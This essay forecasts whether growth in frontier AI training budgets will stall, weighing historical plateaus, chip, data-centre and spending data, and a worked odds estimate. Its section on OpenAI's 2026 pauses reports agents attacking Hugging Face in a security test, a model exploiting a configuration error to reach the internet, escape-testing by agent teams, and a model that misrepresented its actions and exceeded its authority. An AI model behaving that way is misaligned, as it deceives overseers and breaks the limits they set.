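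Frontier AI models may have almost stopped growing in parameters, the values adjusted during training. The consultancy Omdia says parameter counts have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the previous two years, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). This figure comes from a press release, and many developers keep parameter counts secret. If the figure is correct, the rules would miss this slowdown, because a series growing by 5% a year passes the 10% margin after two years and never counts as a plateau. Developers can also increase training compute without adding parameters by training models of the same size on more data.

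### Chips, data centres and spending

The series that outsiders can observe more easily were all still growing in late 2026.

| Series | Recent growth | Latest figure | Plateau under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5× a year since 2020 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Not before July 2028 |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× a year | About $500 million (Grok 4) | Too little published |
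| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× a year since 2024 | – | No |
| Largest AI data centre | 3.3× a year since August 2024 | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | No |
| Capital expenditure of the largest data-centre owners | 1.6× a year since early 2023 | $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | No |

Training compute has grown faster than its cost because each dollar buys more computing every year, so a developer with a flat training budget could still set compute records.

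Chip sales come closest to showing a slowdown. Growth fell from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The history of chip factories shows that a short lull like this is a poor reason to conclude that a cycle has peaked.

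The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and six different sites have held the record. On Epoch AI's schedule, Google's Goodnight will be the next site to take the record, overtaking Colossus 2 in October 2027 after a wait of about a year. Goodnight would then have a capacity of 2 million H100 chips, only a third more than Colossus 2 has now. Two much larger sites should follow by January 2028. The wait would look like a pause in the summer of 2027, but it would be too short to count as one.

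Data centres have also grown faster than the training runs developers are known to have done in them. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of that size the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty of them would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the site could have repeated Grok 4's training in little more than a month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. The size of the largest data centre is therefore unlikely to explain why no run larger than Grok 4's is known. Developers may be using the capacity to run experiments and serve customers, or they may have done larger runs without saying so.

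Capital expenditure is growing more slowly than the other series, but from a much higher level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection. Epoch AI projects $770 billion for the whole year, which would require an average of about $205 billion in each of the three remaining quarters. This spending covers far more than training, and much of it pays for computing that leading AI developers don't use.

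Developers' own spending is rising faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they can rise even if training budgets do not.

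### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026 for safety reasons, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, although it had the money and chips to continue. Earlier slowdowns had come from cost, chip supply or cheaper alternatives.

The first pause came after hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. OpenAI first stopped running its leading models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

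When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before going ahead with the run, according to Help Net Security. Much of its other work on Astra also remained paused until the company could move it to more secure systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

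The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders would have thought the pause was still going on.

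OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model misrepresented its actions and exceeded its authority in internal tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, so the cancellation didn't end the training budget and probably added to it. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

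The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, not counting the separate hold on the largest run. At the trend of one doubling every 5.2 months, that is about a sixth of a doubling, too little to show up in annual data. The pauses did make development more expensive. OpenAI said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that expanded monitoring had increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. A developer can therefore spend more on computing while its largest training run is on hold.

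## When history is a poor guide to AI training budgets

A forecaster who applies the historical record to AI is making an argument with three premises:

1. Training budgets have been flat for several years.
2. Most plateaus in the reference class turned into lasting slowdowns.
3. Training budgets belong in that class.

This argument implies that growth in training budgets will probably not have resumed ten years after the peak. The same argument would lead to the opposite conclusion with a reference class in which most plateaus ended in renewed growth.

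The first premise isn't true yet, as far as outsiders can tell, so the argument is about a plateau that might begin in the next few years. The second is true of the 15 historical cases, although that list probably leaves out many short plateaus. The third is the most doubtful. For it to hold, a training run should share whatever made the past plateaus long, such as a lack of buyers for anything larger, slow construction or a physical limit, though it can differ from an airliner in other ways.

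### Years or missed doublings

A two-year pause in the growth of AI training budgets would be short measured in years but very long measured in missed doublings. At 3.5-fold growth a year, budgets double about every 6.6 months, so the pause would miss 3.6 doublings. At the rate airliner size grew before 1983, it would take a 28-year pause to miss that many.

Missed doublings are a better measure of a plateau's length than calendar time if whatever ends plateaus also happens faster in a fast-growing industry. A training run takes months, and new AI chips come out every year or two, so developers can try several ways around an obstacle in the time it takes to design one airliner. Calendar time is better if a plateau can end only after something slow happens. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Training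 budgets used to double twice a year, but that growth doesn't make recessions end or laws change any sooner.

The historical cases give some support to measuring plateaus in missed doublings rather than years. The ten plateaus with a known doubling time lasted from 3 years to more than 50, but the number of missed doublings ranged from one to six. The two fastest-growing series, processor clock speed and listed supercomputers, also had the shortest plateaus. If AI followed the same pattern, a plateau would last between 7 months and a little over 3 years, so most would end before they were long enough to count as plateaus.

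But this evidence depends heavily on two cases, and in one of them, clock speed, growth never returned. A fast-growing series can also pass the 10% margin soon after its growth collapses, which makes its plateau look short. And if the gap in training compute after AlphaGo Zero was real, it spanned about 11 missed doublings. It seems safest to measure plateaus in years when the obstacle is construction, finance or law, and to give missed doublings more weight when the obstacle is technical.

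### Money that moves elsewhere

A developer can keep its largest run the same size while spending more on experiments, post-training or serving customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Anthropic's accounts show how much room a developer can have to do this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving paying customers, and at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it is divided.

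*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a developer's research computing. A developer that raised this share to half could spend five times as much on its largest run without increasing its total budget. That would be enough to sustain the old rate of growth for about 15 months. The largest run may therefore keep growing for a year or more after total spending has stalled.

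AI models can improve a great deal while training budgets are flat. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best AI systems had gone from solving about 10% of FrontierMath problems to 25% since January, and that such gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They took this as a sign that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

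OpenAI has since published figures that fit this account. They show log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the score changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The score then improved rapidly in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. If the shape is real, pretraining results were almost flat for nearly three years and then improved faster than before, a recovery that few of the historical plateaus had.

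Substitution is not unique to AI, though. As with airliners, a forecast that the largest training run will stay flat could be right, but it would not mean that AI investment or progress had stopped too.

### What a flat budget buys

Better chips let a flat training budget buy 49% more computing each year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Better algorithms also get more out of the same computing. Epoch AI estimates this gain at about threefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, three years of flat budgets would still multiply the largest training run's effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) by about 90. With continued growth in spending, it would increase more than 3,000-fold over the same period.

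Serving customers has become cheaper even faster than chips have improved. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. In this respect, AI is more like solar panels than the steam turbines of the 1970s.

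The difficulty is that better algorithms come partly from experiments, which also need computing. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this. Let Y be METR's time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments and A the quality of algorithms. They assume that the time horizon depends on A × C and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E. In the long run, this gives:

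growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

Growth means growth in logarithms, γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and r measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon.

The model can distinguish two kinds of plateau. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 2.2-fold a year, which, combined with better chips, meant that its computing was growing about 3.3-fold. Suppose C and E have both been growing 3.3-fold a year, and take r as 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. If only the budget for the largest run is frozen, the time horizon grows at about two-thirds of its old rate, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 11 months. If the budget for experiments is frozen too, the time horizon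 grows at one-third of its old rate, and the doubling time becomes 21 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. AI would then not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would take seven years longer than if the past trend continued. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

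Their direct evidence is thin, coming from models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Larger training runs lengthened the time horizon at a roughly constant rate, with some levelling off at the top. When they allowed for that levelling off, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They also assumed that computing, not researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Including researchers' labour made little difference, but the model does not allow for AI systems doing the research themselves and improving algorithms rapidly without more computing.

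### Runs that nobody reports

A plateau in known training runs could be a gap in the data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Anthropic's filing is consistent with either a flat record for training cost or a large, unreported increase. If the company had put all $5.9 billion of its research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 into one run, that run would have cost 12 times as much as Grok 4. If it had put in a tenth of that sum, the share that Whitfill and colleagues assume, the run would have cost slightly more than Grok 4.

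Secrecy makes AI training runs different from most of the historical cases, because engineers could not have hidden a record airliner or power station for years. The closest precedent is the supercomputers missing from the TOP500 list, and the same check applies here. If chip sales and developers' total spending are still rising quickly, three years without a larger known run should count as only weak evidence of a slowdown. If sales and spending have also stopped rising, developers would find it hard to pay for a hidden run much larger than the record.

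### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest possible difference from earlier technologies is that AI might improve itself. Better models could find better algorithms, which would lead to even better models, even if budgets stayed flat. Better models could also bring in more revenue and end the plateau in budgets.

Developers already say that AI contributes to their research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics soon after one upgrade, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining could come as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI develop its successors.

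Yet Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. That is evidence against the idea that feedback has already replaced spending. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) likewise attributes the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly to ordinary advantages, since early success attracts money, customers and talented staff, though it also argues that AI began to speed up its own development in 2026.

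There is also evidence that AI does worse on real research than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would replace human programmers. Naam's comparison casts doubt on the forecast date, but slower growth on messy tasks can still add up to a large effect over ten years.

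Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, which is a weaker form of the same feedback, and clock speed still stopped rising. Feedback would make history a poor guide to AI budgets only if AI removed the particular obstacle holding them back. If that obstacle were a shortage of power stations, better algorithms would allow more training with the electricity available but would not increase the supply.

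### How large can the budgets get?

Finance is the most likely reason for a plateau to last. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million in mid-2025. The table projects that cost forward, assuming it grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Middle of | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| 2027 | $6 billion |
| 2028 | $21 billion |
| 2029 | $75 billion |
| 2030 | $260 billion |
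| 2031 | $920 billion |

Training costs up to 2028 look affordable. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. If revenue doubled every year from then on, the training run projected for 2030 would cost about 6% of it. If revenue grew 50% a year, the run would cost 17%, a large share for one run by one developer. The trend therefore probably cannot continue far beyond 2030 unless AI earns more than any industry ever has.

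When spending stops growing, training compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Six years of fivefold annual growth multiply training compute by about 16,000. With flat budgets and chips that improve 49% a year, another increase of that size would take 24 years. Chip makers with high profits could cut their prices, but halving them would shorten this by less than two years. Chips might also improve by less than 49% a year, because chip makers' research budgets depend partly on AI sales.

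Investment in 2026 showed no sign of such a stop. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditure of $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year before. But Understanding AI also reports that all of them except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so they depend on outside investors. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July, although Anthropic's existing customers are spending far more.

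Anthropic's results support both sides. Its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. But it has agreed to buy as much as $807 billion of computing, chips and data centres over the next decade, though some of the deals are conditional. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, compared with revenue of $81 billion a year at October's rate.

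An estimate cited by Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic can cover its costs through 2030 if its revenue grows by only about 2% a month, or 27% a year, which is far below its recent growth. But revenue growing at that rate could not support training budgets that grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Anthropic could therefore be profitable while its training budget stays flat.

The rules for a resumption are also hard to meet at this scale. Half the old growth rate is 87% a year. If the largest run cost $6 billion in 2027 and stayed flat until 2030, growth at that pace would bring it to about $490 billion by the ten-year check in 2037. By the 25-year check, it would be several quadrillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. An early resumption would therefore have to fade by then, and the 25-year check would almost certainly show a lasting slowdown. Airliners and turbines,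 by contrast, could have kept growing at half their old rate for 25 years without costing more than the world could afford.

### Slow construction, long runs and scarce data

Epoch AI argues that investment will also slow because larger projects take longer. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to the next, and each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the wait. In 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing. At 2.2-fold growth a year, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

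A simplified calculation shows where the five years come from. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of the way to a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes four months longer than the last. The five steps therefore add delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, for a total of 60 months.

Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be half as large. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size normally takes up to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Capital spending also grew 2.2-fold in 2026, so longer lead times had not yet slowed investment among the largest companies. Even if they do, growth would decline gradually. Reaching a trillion dollars by 2035 would still require average growth of 52% a year.

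Part of the earlier growth came from resources that already existed. According to Second Thoughts, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and huge amounts of text were available for training. Second Thoughts also says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The rate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* implies less than 200-fold growth by the spring of 2026. On either figure, AI has used up much of the spare capacity, so growth after a plateau would depend more on new factories and be less likely to return to half its old rate.

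The length of training runs has a limit too. Epoch AI found that it grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 and accounted for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. But a developer that starts a very long run is stuck with the chips and methods it started with, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at rate g, in logarithms, the run that achieves most by a given date has a length of:

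longest useful run = 1 / g

If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, their combined growth rate, g, is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year. The longest useful training run is then 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Reaching this limit would slow growth without stopping it. If the number of chips kept growing as before, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and budgets about 2.5-fold instead of 3.5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

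Data may be a tighter limit. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter of a model. Under this rule, the text needed rises with the square root of training compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as much text. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens if it were all pretraining, and one of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 180 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion. Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that a developer can train on the same text about five times with little loss in performance, which would stretch 36 trillion tokens just far enough for the larger run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP within two years of Grok 4.

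A shortage of training data would be the closest equivalent in AI to the technical faults that stopped steam turbines from growing. A developer with nothing useful to train on would not pay for a larger pretraining run, however much money it had. But reinforcement learning does not need new text from the internet, and models can write some of their own training material. OpenAI's pretraining results improved sharply in 2026, so a lack of data had not stopped its progress by then.

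### Plateaus by decision

Developers or governments could also cause a plateau on purpose. Its length would then depend on the agreement or law rather than the cost of larger runs. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to count as a plateau, and Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

The most specific proposal for an industry-wide limit came from Pachocki in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity that no one will go below until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Perplexity comes from the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next:

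log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the next token)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that produced the mathematical results about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses. Developers use different test data, the measure ignores reasoning and other improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so they are a poor guide to the general abilities of early models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft has published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of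 its models, but Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens the same way.

Under a limit on perplexity, pretraining budgets could shrink, because better chips and algorithms would let developers reach the permitted score for less money. At the rates of improvement Epoch AI used in its analysis of training run length, the cost would fall fourfold a year, so a $6 billion pretraining run would cost less than $400 million two years later. Developers might spend the savings on post-training. A forecaster who saw only the drop in pretraining costs could easily mistake the effect of a successful agreement for a loss of interest in AI.

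In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the proposal but expect problems. A company could game a limit on how low perplexity can go by training a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, since its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a change in the training objective or the tokens could make it unclear whether a company was cheating. Post-training might also be enough to produce an AI better than any human researcher, which could then find a way around the limit.

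Their other main concern is that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could catch up quickly, perhaps nearly to the old trend. At the rates above, two years of unused improvements in chips and algorithms would make the same budget 16 times as effective. Most historical plateaus left no such backlog of improvements. When turbines began growing again in 1953, the size of the largest unit did not jump to the old trend line.

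Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile, because it would provide more time and developers might lift the limit gradually. They would also prefer to restrict progress on pretraining algorithms. That would leave a smaller reserve, so growth after the limit ended would look more like growth after an ordinary plateau.

An agreed plateau could end because developers reached the safety milestone, because one of them broke the agreement, or because a company outside it caught up. Such an agreement might be fragile. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. He reports in *AI #197* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include. A law would be harder for one company to abandon. But US lawmakers might limit data centre construction instead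 of training, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and many of their candidates had opposed new data centres.

Past restrictions are little help in predicting how long a new one would last. The United States lifted its rules against gas-fired power within about a decade, but its ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50 years. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the restriction's backers still had the political support to keep it.

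### A worked forecast

Suppose the largest known training run costs $6 billion in 2027, and by 2030 no run has cost more than 10% above that. What is the chance that this will count as a lasting slowdown in 2037?

One reasonable starting point is the ten-year estimate that treats related plateaus as a single case, which is 83%, or odds of about 5 to 1. Two readers then multiply the odds by numbers that reflect how AI differs from the historical cases. A number above 1 raises the odds of a lasting slowdown, and a number below 1 lowers them. These numbers are judgements, chosen to show how the method works.

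| Condition | Reader who expects a recovery | Reader who expects a lasting slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | 0.5 | 1 |
| Substitution | 1 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Feedback | 0.3 | 1 |
| Finance and lead times | 1.5 | 3 |
| Run length and data | 1 | 1.3 |
| All conditions multiplied | 0.135 | 5.3 |
| Chance of a lasting slowdown | 40% | 96% |

The first reader thinks ten years is a long time in AI and that better models will probably earn enough to pay for larger training runs. The second thinks developers will find cheaper ways to improve their models and doubts anyone will pay for runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Both leave efficiency at 1, because cheaper computing gives developers less reason to raise their budgets but also makes more uses of AI profitable.

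Each reader's estimate also depends on the base rate. With the 52% rate that allows for ten missing short plateaus, the first reader would put the chance of a lasting slowdown at 13% and the second at 85%.

Adjusting for feedback makes the most difference for the first reader, whose estimate would rise from 40% to 69% without it. The second reader's estimate would still be 89% even if they accepted the first reader's number for feedback, because the growth required is so large.

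Multiplying the adjustments treats them as independent, but they aren't. For example, feedback would raise revenue, which would loosen the financial limits. Some of the historical cases also stalled for lack of money or customers, so the 83% already partly reflects those problems. The adjustments should cover only how much more or less serious those problems are in AI, and should probably be smaller than those in either column.

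When a plateau results from a decision to limit spending, it makes more sense to estimate two chances directly. The first is the chance that the limit ends early enough to leave three years of growth before 2037, and the second is the chance that growth then returns to at least half its old rate. If a reader put these at 60% and 70%, multiplying them would give a 42% chance of a resumption and leave a 58% chance of a lasting slowdown. A reader who expected the agreement behind the limit to collapse within a year or two, with several years of unused algorithms available, would give a resumption a much higher chance.
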